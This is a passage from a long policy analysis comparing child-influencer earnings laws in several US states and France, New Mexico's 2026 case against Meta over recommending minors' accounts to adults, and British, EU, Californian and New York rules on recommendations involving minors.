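The California law is not entirely consistent, though. The 0.65 appears in the section on record-keeping, but the section that creates the trust gives the child a percentage in proportion to her appearances, which would be $4,000. Lawyers have read the law both ways. *Whose money is it?* (Prager, 2024) uses the 65 per cent, while *The Dark Reality of Family Vlogging* (2025), an article on a University of Minnesota law journals site, describes a rule under which a child who appears in 40 per cent of the content gets 40 per cent of the profits.

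| State | Age covered | Main threshold | Share for the child | Owed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Under 16 | Child in 30% of paid video over 30 days | At least half her share of the content | $2,000 |
| California | Under 18 | Child in 30% of paid videos or images, and $1,250 earned that month | 65% of her share of the content | $2,600 |
| Minnesota | Under 18 | Children in 30% of paid video over 30 days | A percentage from age 14, everything below 14 | $10,000 |
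| Utah | Under 18 | More than $150,000 a year from content featuring children | 15% | Nothing |

The Utah family would owe nothing because the $120,000 it earns a year is below the threshold reported in Castle Country Radio's *Utah Child Influencers Would See Money Earned From Online Content* (2025). Child performers in film and television qualify at a much lower income of $20,000 a year, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2025). Even above the threshold, the Utah Legislature's *Child Actor Regulations* (2025) exempts creators' own children in some circumstances and lets a parent serve as trustee in others.

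Minnesota is much stricter about younger children. It bans children under 14 from working in content creation, which the Minnesota House of Representatives (2024) explains as appearing in more than 30 per cent of a creator's videos. If parents break the rule, the child is entitled to all the proceeds, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Child Labor Minnesota*, a guide for employers. Minnesota also counts siblings together. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Compensation for Internet Content Creation*, three children who each appear in a different 15 per cent of the footage would have a combined share of 45 per cent. In Illinois, none of the three would reach 30 per cent, so their parents would owe them nothing.

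All these laws have large gaps. Families owe their children nothing if their videos make no money. The formula in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0556* covers only video, so a parent who sells sponsored photos of a daughter in dancewear does not owe her a share under it. Illinois gives these children a claim to money but exempts them from the rest of its child labour law, including the requirement for an employment certificate. The family-video rules in Illinois and California do not cover teenagers who produce their own videos, although California's Assembly Bill 1880, also from 2024, extends the Coogan Law to minors who earn money on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok.

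Illinois and California also require that a post get enough views for the platform to pay for them, or that the parent receive at least ten cents per view. When a sponsor pays a fixed fee, a larger audience can therefore take a post outside the law. If a leotard company pays $3,000 for a post that 50,000 people see, the rate is six cents per view, and the post does not qualify unless the platform also pays for that number of views. With only 20,000 views, the rate would be 15 cents and the post would qualify. Minnesota avoids most of this problem by setting its rate at one cent per view, according to the Star Tribune's *New Minnesota law regulates role of minors in social media content*.

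### Whether a trust fund discourages posting

California's formula puts 26 per cent of the example family's income in trust, which might persuade some parents that the channel is no longer worth the trouble. But parents who continue still keep 74 cents of every additional dollar. If strangers with a sexual interest in the daughter doubled the channel's views and income, the trust would receive $5,200 a month and the parents $14,800, each twice as much as before. The formula only somewhat reduces the parents' strong financial reason to welcome those viewers.

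A family that lives on the income might even try to replace what the law took by exposing their daughter more. In Wei, Yang and Chen's YouTube study, exploitative videos had about a third more views. If the exploitation itself attracted those views, and income rose by the same proportion, the parents' part would rise from $7,400 to about $9,870, recovering nearly everything the law took.

Requiring parents to put part of a child's earnings in a trust may also make it easier for them to justify running the child's account. The Midwestern mother who ran her daughter's Instagram account was already saving money for the girl. Such a law would have changed little, except that she could have cited it as proof that the account was in her daughter's interest. The girl would also have had a legal right to earnings that depended on the size of her audience.

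Minnesota's rule for under-14s should discourage parents much more, because those who obey it can't build a paid channel around a young child and those who break it are supposed to keep none of the money. Parents could still benefit in other ways, such as by gaining followers for their own business. Every state's formula is hard to apply to free clothes such as leotards, because parents can't put a percentage of a garment in a trust account.

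The 30 per cent threshold could reduce children's appearances slightly. If the daughter in the example were on screen for 120 of the 400 minutes, her parents would owe her $1,950 under California's formula. Cutting one minute would bring her below 30 per cent, and they would owe nothing. Some families will surely notice this, but appearing for one minute less a month would hardly make a girl less visible to predatory viewers.

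These effects oppose one another, and reading the laws is not enough to determine which is largest. Researchers could compare Illinois family channels before and after July 2024 with channels in states that had no such law, and check whether children's time on screen began to cluster just below 30 per cent. Parents must already record how many minutes each child appears, but the Illinois and California laws give only the child a right to see those records.

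Enforcement in Illinois and California also depends on the child, who can sue for the money she should have received, punitive damages and legal costs. In Illinois she must show that the parent broke the law knowingly or recklessly, while in California she need only show that the parent should have known. A nine-year-old would normally need an adult to bring the case, most likely a parent, so many cases will have to wait until the child grows up, when the evidence may be gone. Minnesota makes creators keep their records until the child turns 21. Utah requires them to keep each record for only two years, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, so an 18-year-old may find no record of what her parents earned from her when she was nine.

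### Deletion at eighteen

Because compensation doesn't restore a child's privacy, legislators in several places have tried to address privacy separately. An early version of the Illinois bill would have protected children's privacy "upon maturation", but the final law has no right to deletion. Utah's law does include one. Its sponsor, Doug Owens, presented the right to ask for deletion as one of the bill's benefits, alongside the trust fund, according to KSL's *Kids featured in their influencer-parents' social media would have protections*. A woman who had grown up on her mother's YouTube channel, which had more than 2.5 million followers, campaigned for the bill after her mother's arrest and trial.

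California added a similar right on 30 September 2026, when its governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1247* (2026). An adult whose parents featured her in paid content as a child can ask them to delete it or edit her out, and can sue if they refuse. No legislator in either house voted against the bill in its final votes. Its supporters included the American Academy of Pediatrics and the campaign group Quit Clicking Kids, according to a California State Assembly analysis, while the Civil Justice Association of California opposed it.

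The California law also requires platforms to provide a way to submit the request. The version that senators amended in April gave a platform three business days to pass a request to the parent, who then had ten business days to act or face damages of $3,000 a day. Net Influencer's *California bill giving former child influencers the right to erase monetized content* reports that the April amendment limited the right to people who had appeared in at least 30 per cent of a creator's paid content. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, told Jefferson Public Radio (2026) that companies would decide how the request mechanism worked.

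Deletion at 18 could be very valuable to someone who doesn't want a future employer to find videos of her potty training, but it comes far too late to protect her from a predatory audience. A girl whose mother opens an account when she is six has to wait 12 years, during which a recommendation system can show her to new strangers every day. By then men may have saved the pictures and traded them elsewhere, as they did with photos of the Midwestern mother's daughter, and a request to her parents won't remove those copies.

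Under France's 2020 law, a minor can use the right to erase personal data without a parent's consent, and video-sharing platforms must remove a child's videos when she asks them directly, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The 2024 law lets France's data protection authority seek an urgent court order if a company refuses or ignores a minor's request, according to another of the Observatory's summaries. These rights could help a 13-year-old who is embarrassed by her parents' channel, but they are of little use to a six-year-old. Even a teenager would have to be willing to cut off part of her family's income.

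### Pay and privacy without limits on the audience

The American sponsors can fairly reply that they never set out to regulate recommendations. Senator Steve Padilla's office said in *Senator Padilla Introduces Child Content Creator Rights Act* that the trust bill would give minors "fair financial benefits from the use of their image", and Padilla described the deletion bill as returning control of that image to the child. Matthew Bodie, a labour law professor, told the Star Tribune that Minnesota had modelled its law on child labour laws. Such a law can succeed if it gets children paid, even if it does not change who watches them.

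France's 2024 law is harder to defend on the same grounds. A brief on the bill, Sénat's *Garantir le respect du droit à l'image des enfants* (2023), links children's image rights to commercial exploitation, harassment and child sexual abuse, and notes that some parents post to gain followers or views. Yet the bill's main purpose was to make parents more aware of the consequences, according to a later Sénat report. Awareness might help a father who has never thought about who sees his holiday photos. But the parents whose interests conflict most with their child's may already understand the audience, since they can see it in their follower statistics.

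e-Enfance makes the broader criticism that children's exposure online rests largely on the consent of the adults who decide to expose them. It wants platforms to do more to prevent and detect harmful content featuring minors, instead of leaving the matter to families.

The existing laws require very little of platforms. Illinois's law expressly affects only the creator and the child. California's trust law defines "online platform" in detail but gives platforms no duties. France's 2020 law goes further by calling for platforms to adopt charters on matters such as reporting, detecting content that harms a child's dignity and stopping the commercial profiling of children who appear in videos. The profiling commitment, like Brazil's ban on profiling minors for advertising, does not cover data about the adults who watch. The charters need not address ranking, and the regulator's role is to promote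 them and report on how well they work.

Parents can therefore comply with every one of these laws, keeping records and putting money in trust until the child turns 18, while Instagram or YouTube recommends the account mostly to adult men. The platforms still choose whom to show it to by predicting who will watch. Meta promised in 2025 to avoid recommending parent-run accounts to suspicious adults. That promise applies whether or not the parents earn anything, and it doesn't provide the child with any money.

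Of the procedures described here, only French approval could consider the audience before more videos go online. The committee already considers the child's physical and psychological health, and the authorities can refuse to renew an approval after a year. The authorities could also ask the parents for the account's follower statistics, though the 2020 law does not require the authorities to do so.

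## New Mexico's case against Meta, 2023 to 2026

The child-influencer laws leave platforms free to choose who sees a child. On 6 August 2026, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe restricted that choice by barring Meta, within the state, from recommending minors' accounts to adults they are not connected to. He also ordered the company to pay $567 million, on top of the $375 million a jury had set in March. He had found that Meta's recommendation algorithms match children with predators, but he refused to order any change to their design.

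### The complaint and the decoy accounts

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on 5 December 2023. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the New Mexico Department of Justice's own briefing on the case, lists the main allegations: that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its employees; that its recommendation systems directed children's accounts towards sexually explicit material, predatory adults and networks trading in exploitative content; and that, without meaningful age checks, adults could easily find and solicit children.

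Part of the complaint was based on decoy accounts, in which investigators posed as children aged 14 or younger. According to the complaint, Meta's platforms showed these accounts sexual images even though the accounts had shown no interest in them, and dozens of adults contacted the accounts. Meta called the investigation ethically compromised.

Decoy accounts can record the whole sequence from an account's first day to a stranger's first message, which internal documents rarely do. But like other test accounts, they can't show how often real users have the same experience. A decoy that accepts every friend request will also connect with strangers much faster than most 13-year-olds do.

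This weakness matters less to the final judgment than to the complaint, because the judge's findings on matching cited Meta's documents and testimony from people who had worked there, and did not mention the decoys.

### What the jury counted

The judge split the trial in two. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard the claims under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

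To count violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used Meta's platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if properly informed. According to Meta's internal data, an average of 180,116 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024. The jury's count of 75,000 is about 42 per cent of that average, but a smaller share of all the teenagers who used Instagram at some point in those years, because new teenagers joined as others turned 18.

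The verdict therefore concerns what Meta told people. A girl could be one of the 75,000 even if Instagram never suggested her to a predator, as long as she would have avoided the app had she known the risks. Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B* reports that the jury also found Meta had exposed children to sexual predators, but the number of violations doesn't measure how often that happened.

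New Mexico won a much larger sum from Meta in October 2026, in a separate case about user data. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) explains that the jury multiplied 26 misleading statements by their potential audience to get more than 43 million violations. Legal experts thought this count was vulnerable on appeal because the state had not proved that any particular person saw the statements. The 75,000 figure seems easier to defend because it counts each young person once, though jurors still had to estimate what tens of thousands of teenagers would have done with better information.

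### The judge's findings on matching

The judge heard the second phase, on public nuisance, without a jury from 4 to 22 May. In New Mexico, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public. Past cases concerned harms such as junkyard smoke and sewage in groundwater. A court can order whoever causes a nuisance to abate it, which means stopping it and repairing the continuing harm.

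Meta's lawyers argued for a limited remedy by comparing the company to a polluting factory. They said a court could make a factory stop its emissions but could not demolish it or obstruct production. The judge adopted the comparison, treating Meta's platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

The judge found that Meta's engagement-based features recommend "the accounts of vulnerable children to adult sexual predators, and vice versa", whenever the algorithms predict that this will produce engagement. He relied partly on testimony from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that its ranking had become better at understanding people's interests and connecting them with content. Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director, had explained that if a person's interest is little girls, the system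 will connect that person with little girls. The judge also cited the internal documents from 2019 and 2020 on recommendations shown to groomers and on People You May Know.

Later in the judgment, he wrote that for sextortion, grooming and similar abuse, "the algorithmically recommended connections of adults and adolescents" create the most significant harm. He contrasted this with WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, which doesn't recommend people or content. He found that WhatsApp was not a contributing cause of the nuisance and left it out of his orders.

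This is the strongest statement about what recommendations do to children that any court has made in the cases described here, but the evidence behind it is weaker than the wording suggests. WhatsApp differs from Instagram in many ways besides its lack of recommendations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recommendations. A child psychiatrist, Kimothi Cain, also testified that social media including WhatsApp lets predators target children from anywhere. The state's own designated witness, Krystal Adams, identified Snapchat as the main platform criminals use for sextortion. Some of those criminals may have found their victims through Instagram's suggestions before moving to Snapchat, but the judgment doesn't trace such cases.

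The judge also did not quantify the harm from recommendations. Jennifer O'Brien, an expert on child sexual abuse, estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023. Her estimate was not limited to abuse on Meta's platforms or by adults whom Meta's algorithms had introduced. The finding is best read as a judge's conclusion, after hearing both sides, about the most important mechanism. That mechanism's share of the abuse is unknown.

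### Narayanan's other goals for the system

If engagement prediction causes the match, Meta could train the system to predict something else. Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, said Meta could optimise for educational goals or give safety and well-being more weight. He said it could also ask users more often what they value and rely less on signals that reflect impulse. It could measure value over the long run instead of in the very short experiments that he found were common practice at the company.

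He said that an algorithm improves at whatever its developers measure. "Right now it's getting better at showing engaging content," he said, but it could get better at safety goals instead.

Most of these changes would help a teenager who regrets spending three hours on Reels, but would do little about a predatory viewer, who may have no such regrets. The exception is adding safety to the training objective, as long as that includes the safety of the children he sees.

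In a hypothetical example, Instagram could predict the chance that suggesting a teenager to an adult will lead to a follow request, then subtract 12 times the chance that the teenager will block or report the adult. It would make the suggestion only if the result was above zero.

| Adult | Chance of a follow request | Chance of a block or report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teenager's aunt | 5% | 0.1% | 0.038 |
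| A man who sends unwelcome messages | 22% | 2% | −0.020 |
| A man who watches silently | 22% | 0.1% | 0.208 |

If the system ranked by engagement alone, both men would score higher than the aunt. The safety term removes the man who sends messages and keeps the aunt, which a blunter rule could not do. But the silent man still scores highest, because Meta trains the safety term on a record of harm and nobody has reported him.

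Narayanan's testimony did not include a measurement of how many matches between children and predators another goal would have prevented.

### The ban on recommending minors to adults

The judge chose a blanket five-year ban, under which Meta may "in no circumstances" recommend the account of a user under 18 to an unconnected adult. He still allowed adults to search for a particular teenager by name or username, so that relatives and family friends can find one another.

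This recommendation ban is much broader than Meta's 2021 ban, which applied only to adults its classifier had flagged. Under the new ban, Meta cannot recommend teenagers to the silent man, the man who sends messages or the aunt.

Related rules limit what an adult can do after finding a minor's account. Minors' Instagram accounts must be private by default, and their Facebook friends must by default be other minors. Adults may not message minors they aren't connected to. Teenagers need a parent's or guardian's approval to change the defaults, unless they can prove that they are legally emancipated.

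The ban still covers only part of the matching that the judge described:

| What the system might recommend | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| A teenager's account to an unconnected adult | Banned |
| An adult's account to a teenager | No general ban |
| A parent-run account to an adult | Outside the ban, because the account belongs to an adult |
| A child's video to an adult | No express rule, though private accounts keep many teenagers' posts out of strangers' feeds |

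The second row is surprising because the judge had found that the system suggests adults to teenagers as well as teenagers to adults. The default on Facebook should stop most teenagers from befriending an adult whom Meta suggests. But on Instagram, a 14-year-old could see a man among her suggestions and follow him, and the judgment doesn't specify whether that makes them connected. This gap could be large, given how many potential violators Meta's 2022 audit found among teenagers' suggestions. Meta's existing filter should still remove adults the company already suspects, and the order bars Meta from weakening the required protections.

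The third row does not cover the youngest children. Their parents' accounts can keep appearing in men's suggestions unless Meta's own measures from 2025 prevent it.

The protections for minors also depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. The judge called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but concluded that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to check their age. He rejected the state's proposals, one of which would have had young users go before a judge to establish their age. He instead adopted measures that Meta had suggested, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must look for posts in which users reveal a different age, try within two years to build a model that predicts whether someone is under 13, and treat anyone it believes to be a minor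 as one until that person proves otherwise.

The New Mexico Department of Justice lists "rigorous age verification" among the reforms it won, but the judge described the measures more accurately.

Other orders require Meta to disable every account of an adult it finds sexually exploiting a child, after a single offence, and to have a human review reports of exploitation within 48 hours. Humans must also check reports of new CSAM before Meta sends them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A New Mexico police commander, Jonathan Talley, had testified that officers needed a warrant to open about 75 per cent of Meta's reports for the state, because nobody at Meta had looked at the contents, and that most of the reports were junk. These measures may catch more offenders, but they take effect after an adult has reached a child or shared an image.

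### The money

New Mexico law generally does not allow damages for this kind of nuisance, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains, so the judge instead ordered steps to remedy it. The $567 million goes into a fund that the state must spend within five years. The largest part, $420 million, pays for treatment. Another $90 million is for screening and assessment, and $33 million is for prevention, including internet safety training for teachers and health workers.

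The state had requested far more in May, $3.7 billion, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). The judge cut the state's 15-year plan to five years, refused to fund new clinics and reduced the amount again because other companies had contributed to the harm.

The penalty and the fund total $942 million. *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) compares this with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days, so the orders about its products could matter more to the company than the payment.

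### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

The state had also asked for orders about the algorithms themselves. The judge granted none, and gave several reasons.

He called the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Narayanan's list, for example, includes giving safety more weight but doesn't specify how much, so nobody could tell whether Meta had complied. The recommendation ban is far easier to enforce, because recommending even one known minor to an unconnected adult violates it.

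He also thought the requests would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, like putting the factory into receivership to control its smoke. He said the whole industry uses autoplay, infinite scroll and content recommendations, but only Meta was before him, so restricting them could damage Meta and leave its competitors untouched. Surveys in the trial record showed that 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 per cent used TikTok and 50 per cent used Instagram. He predicted that strict age checks on Meta's platforms would send young people to other platforms.

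Finally, he concluded that the state's requests would change how Meta displays content and so would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

The judge had signalled this caution as the trial ended, saying, "I am not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one," according to News From The States.

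The objection about vagueness is convincing against the requests as he described them, but more specific requests could avoid it. The judgment discusses a 1974 case in which New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld an order that a city improve the quality of its sewage effluent. That order set a result for the treatment plant to achieve. Biedscheid similarly required Meta to raise its detection rate for new CSAM by at least 5 per cent over the five years. He could also have told Meta to count how often it recommends parent-run accounts to adults it has flagged, and to reduce that number by a fixed amount. Meta's analysts made counts of this kind in 2019.

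The worry that users would leave for competitors is also weaker for some changes than for others. A teenager might leave Instagram for TikTok if Instagram stopped recommending videos, but she would have much less reason to leave if it stopped showing videos of six-year-olds to men it already suspects of being predators. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, because even an order that narrow would control which posts certain people see.

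The judge also refused to appoint a child safety monitor, again finding the proposed role vague. Meta will instead publish reports on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if Meta falls short. Meta must also keep a library of public posts open to researchers, and university boards, not the company, will decide who qualifies. The library could help researchers study what people post, but it wouldn't show which adults Meta had recommended a child to.

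### Section 230 as a defence and as a limit

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, no provider of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from somebody else. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. Meta argued that the law also protected it from the nuisance claim.

To avoid Section 230, New Mexico based its complaint on how Meta designed its products and what it said about them, not on Meta's role as a publisher. The judge accepted that approach. Under the test he applied, Section 230 blocks a claim if the duty the defendant allegedly broke comes from being a publisher, such as a duty to remove a harmful post. A claim based on another duty, such as a duty to design a reasonably safe product, can go ahead.

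No New Mexico precedent settled the question, so he relied on three decisions from elsewhere. Nevada's Supreme Court had allowed a claim that TikTok designed addictive features that harmed young users. A federal appeals court had allowed a claim against Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous behaviour. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court considered a case in which TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old, who died. It held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's content.

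In deciding the remedy, the judge then used the same law as a reason to leave the algorithms alone. He never sets out in one place how this fits with his decision on liability, but his reasoning can be reconstructed. He decided liability by asking what Meta had done wrong, and the remedy by asking what an order would make it do. A company can be responsible for harm from a badly designed product, but an order about how to arrange users' posts would still put the court in charge of its publishing. He favoured remedies that leave the posts as they are, such as warnings, default settings and limits on who can contact whom.

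There is a good case for separating the two questions. A court can make a newspaper pay for a libel, but it could hardly tell the editor how to choose the front page for the next five years. Orders about future speech can suppress much harmless material along with the harmful, and a company that fears contempt of court will probably remove more than it has to. The distinction also let the judge act at all, since he might have felt obliged to find Meta liable for less if every remedy had to reach as far as the finding of liability.

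The argument against this distinction begins with the sentence the judge quoted from Section 230, which bars treating a company as the publisher of somebody else's information, whether the company is being made to pay or to change. If Meta's recommendations are its own conduct, as *Anderson* implies, an order to change them doesn't treat Meta as the publisher of users' posts. If recommending posts is publishing, Meta should have had a defence to the part of the claim that depends on recommendations. Meta can make the second argument on appeal, citing the judge's statement that content recommendations have "clear Section 230 and First Amendment implications".

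The recommendation ban doesn't fit easily on either side of the line, because it is a rule about what the algorithm may produce. The judge seems to treat suggesting a person as different from arranging posts. That distinction makes sense as a description of the danger, since an introduction leads directly to contact, but it is open to legal challenge. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithms even when they suggested friends, although one judge dissented on the ground that bringing people together goes beyond publishing. That decision doesn't bind New Mexico's courts, but Meta could cite it.

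The First Amendment supports the judge's distinction better than Section 230 does. If a ranking algorithm is the company's own expression, Section 230 does not protect it, but the First Amendment may limit how far a court can dictate its design. The reasoning that helped New Mexico establish liability would then make an order to redesign the algorithm harder to defend. It is still debatable how much expression there is in a prediction that a particular man will follow a particular girl's account.

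### The appeal and the limits of one state's order

After the ruling, Meta said that it would appeal and that it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online" (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The company maintains that it has been open about how hard it is to identify bad actors. The judge wrote that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the case.

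Before the judge decided the remedy, Meta threatened to leave the state. Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico* quotes Meta's lawyers as saying that separate apps for New Mexico's residents made no economic or engineering sense. They also complained that the state had singled Meta out among platforms popular with young people. The judge partly met that complaint by refusing to burden one competitor heavily.

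The order protects only minors in New Mexico, where 195,453 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in March 2024. Meta should no longer suggest those minors to adults they aren't connected to, presumably wherever the adults live. Meta could still suggest a minor in Texas to an adult in New Mexico.

Most other states settled with Meta instead. In August Meta agreed to a settlement of about $17 billion over young people's use of its platforms, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved it for 29 states. Steven Perfrement, a lawyer for New Mexico, told legislators that the state would probably receive the settlement's protections too, because Meta finds it hard to vary its products within small areas. Meta had cited much the same difficulty as a reason to withdraw. New Mexico's Department of Justice says the state's own order has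 stronger protections against adults who target children in private messages, and that the state won more than eight times as much money per resident as it would have by joining the settlement.

Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Searchlight New Mexico reported in late August that Meta had not yet filed its appeal but had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting the money during the appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to last months or even years and planned to seek payment while it continued, according to KANW (2026).

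Posting a bond could delay the recommendation ban as well as the payment. If Meta posts one, the judgment pauses the five-year period during an appeal. The wording leaves unclear whether Meta must obey the ban during the pause, but the judge limited Meta's duties to those five years, so Meta can argue that they are on hold. If they were, and the appeals took two years, a girl who was 13 at the time of the judgment would be 15 before the ban protected her. Meta's first compliance report is due on 31 December 2026, unless an appeal postpones that too.

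## British, European and American rules on recommending to and about minors

The New Mexico order binds one company in one state. Britain, the European Union, California and New York have rules that apply to many platforms. Most of these rules govern what platforms may show children, and fewer limit which adults a platform may recommend a child to.

### Britain's defaults for account suggestions

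Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk that people will use their services for crimes such as grooming, and to take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends steps in codes of practice. The codes on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Obligations to introduce defaults protections for minors*.

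Ofcom recommends that, by default, platforms should not suggest children's accounts to anyone or show children suggestions of other accounts. It calls these suggestions "network expansion prompts". Unlike Meta's filter for suspicious adults, this default depends only on age, so platforms also stop suggesting classmates to one another.

Platforms should also hide children's friend lists and leave children out of the friend lists that other users display. That would make it harder for a man to find the children in a swimming club by going from one friend list to the next. An adult should be able to message a child only if the child has followed him or accepted his request.

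These recommendations apply to any service at high risk of grooming and to large services at medium risk, but only as far as the service can already tell a user's age. A 14-year-old who registered as 19 may get none of the protections. A child can also switch off the defaults without a parent's permission after reading a warning.

Ofcom has a separate recommendation for companies that test changes to their content recommendations on real users. If the service carries enough risk, the company should count the items it identifies as illegal after complaints, the times it displayed them and the people who saw them. Such a test would record nothing in the swimming example, because the video is legal and its 500 viewers would be unlikely to complain. Ofcom does not ask companies to count how often they recommend children's videos to adults they already suspect.

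### Snap's agreement and Meta's reluctance

In March 2026, a year after the codes took effect, Ofcom wrote to the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to demand better protection for children. It described their replies in *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026).

Snap agreed to adopt all the grooming measures. It promised to stop showing account suggestions to children by default and to stop suggesting children to unknown adults. The effectiveness of these changes will depend largely on how Snap decides that an adult is unknown, since shared friends are a poor test. Snap also promised to check the ages of all its British users over the summer, so that the defaults would apply to teenagers who had registered as adults.

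Meta agreed to hide teenagers' connection lists on Instagram and to use AI to detect sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers. It did not agree to the default on account suggestions, which Ofcom considers key to protecting children from strangers. Ofcom said it would keep pressing the company.

Meta's position may be legal. A platform can meet its duty in another way if it records what it has done and why that is enough, so Meta could argue that its filter for suspicious adults is an adequate alternative. Its letter to Ofcom is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta made that argument or offered figures to support it.

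### Europe's guidelines on minors

Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission published guidelines on how to comply on 14 July 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025). 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the article still applies to a platform that bans minors in its terms but does nothing effective to keep them out, and that most small companies are exempt. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess compliance with the article.

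The final text from the European Commission (2025) recommends that, by default, platforms show a minor's posts only to accounts the minor has accepted and turn off recommendations of other accounts. It also says that, whatever settings the minor chooses, platforms should never include minors' accounts in contact suggestions to adults and should not recommend adults to minors.

This is a recommendation ban in both directions. It is stricter than Ofcom's default because a teenager can't switch it off, and wider than the New Mexico order, which has no general ban on suggesting adults to teenagers. The Commission also wants platforms to stop recommending accounts that are likely to be fake minors. Adults have used such accounts to evade Meta's message limits, although a platform would need a model to detect them.

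Under the Commission's guidelines, platforms making recommendations to minors should also prioritise explicit signals, such as chosen topics, survey answers and reports, over implicit ones, such as viewing time and clicks. They should use implicit signals only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests.

This advice comes closest of all the rules compared here to changing the engagement objective, because platforms that rely less on viewing time have less reason to maximise it. It could help a teenager who keeps watching videos that upset her a lot. But the advice covers only what platforms show to minors. Extending it to adults would do little about predatory viewers, who could truthfully state their interests in a list of topics or a survey.

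Under another provision, which may reach further, platforms should ensure that their recommendation systems do not facilitate criminal offences against minors. The Commission counts contact suggestions, advertising and search autocomplete as recommendations. Read broadly, the provision would cover a system that introduces buyers of CSAM to sellers or suggests a dancer's account to a man who sends children sexual messages. It is much less clear that it covers recommending a legal pool video to a man who only watches.

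The ban on pairing adults with minors covers contact suggestions but not content recommendations, so it doesn't stop an adult's feed from showing a video by a 16-year-old who has made her account public. It also doesn't cover parent-run accounts.

### Feed laws in California and New York

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, signed in September 2024, restricts "addictive feeds", which it defines as feeds that select or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or their device. PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026) sets out the main provisions. A company may not give such a feed to someone it knows is a minor unless a parent consents. Parents must be able to limit daily access to the feed, with a default of one hour, and to choose a feed that uses no information about the child except age. From 1 January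 2027, companies must also follow state rules for assessing whether a user is a minor.

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before they rank a minor's feed using the minor's data, or send notifications about such a feed overnight. The legislature left it to the state's attorney general to write detailed rules before the restrictions took effect.

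The feed provisions remove much of the data used to rank content, but they don't stop companies from ranking it for engagement. A company could still show every 14-year-old whatever keeps the average 14-year-old watching.

They also apply to the wrong person's feed for keeping children away from predatory adults. A feed that doesn't use personal data would prevent the match in the swimming example, because everyone would get the cooking clip. But California and New York require such a feed only for minors. The predatory viewer is an adult, so his feed can still draw on everything he has watched. Very large platforms in the European Union must offer all users a feed without profiling, but a man who likes his recommendations has no reason to choose it.

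A separate provision of California's act limits who can see minors' accounts by making them private by default unless a parent consents to a change, according to Common Sense Media (2025), an advocacy group that supported the law. New York's 2024 act has no equivalent provision. California's definition of a feed refers to "pieces of media" that users generate or share, so it probably doesn't cover a list of suggested accounts.

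| Rule | Kind of rule | Does it limit which adults see the child? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: account suggestions | Changes a default, in both directions | Yes, unless the child switches it off |
| Britain: tests of content recommendations | Requires an assessment of risk | No, it counts illegal content |
| EU: account suggestions | Bans a pairing, in both directions | Yes, for accounts that minors hold |
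| EU: private accounts | Changes a default | Yes, unless the minor changes it |
| EU: signals for recommendations | Could alter the objective | No, it covers the minor's own feed |
| California: private accounts | Changes a default | Yes, unless a parent agrees to a change |
| California and New York: feeds | Restricts the data used in ranking | No, it covers the minor's own feed |

### The dispute over whether ranking is speech

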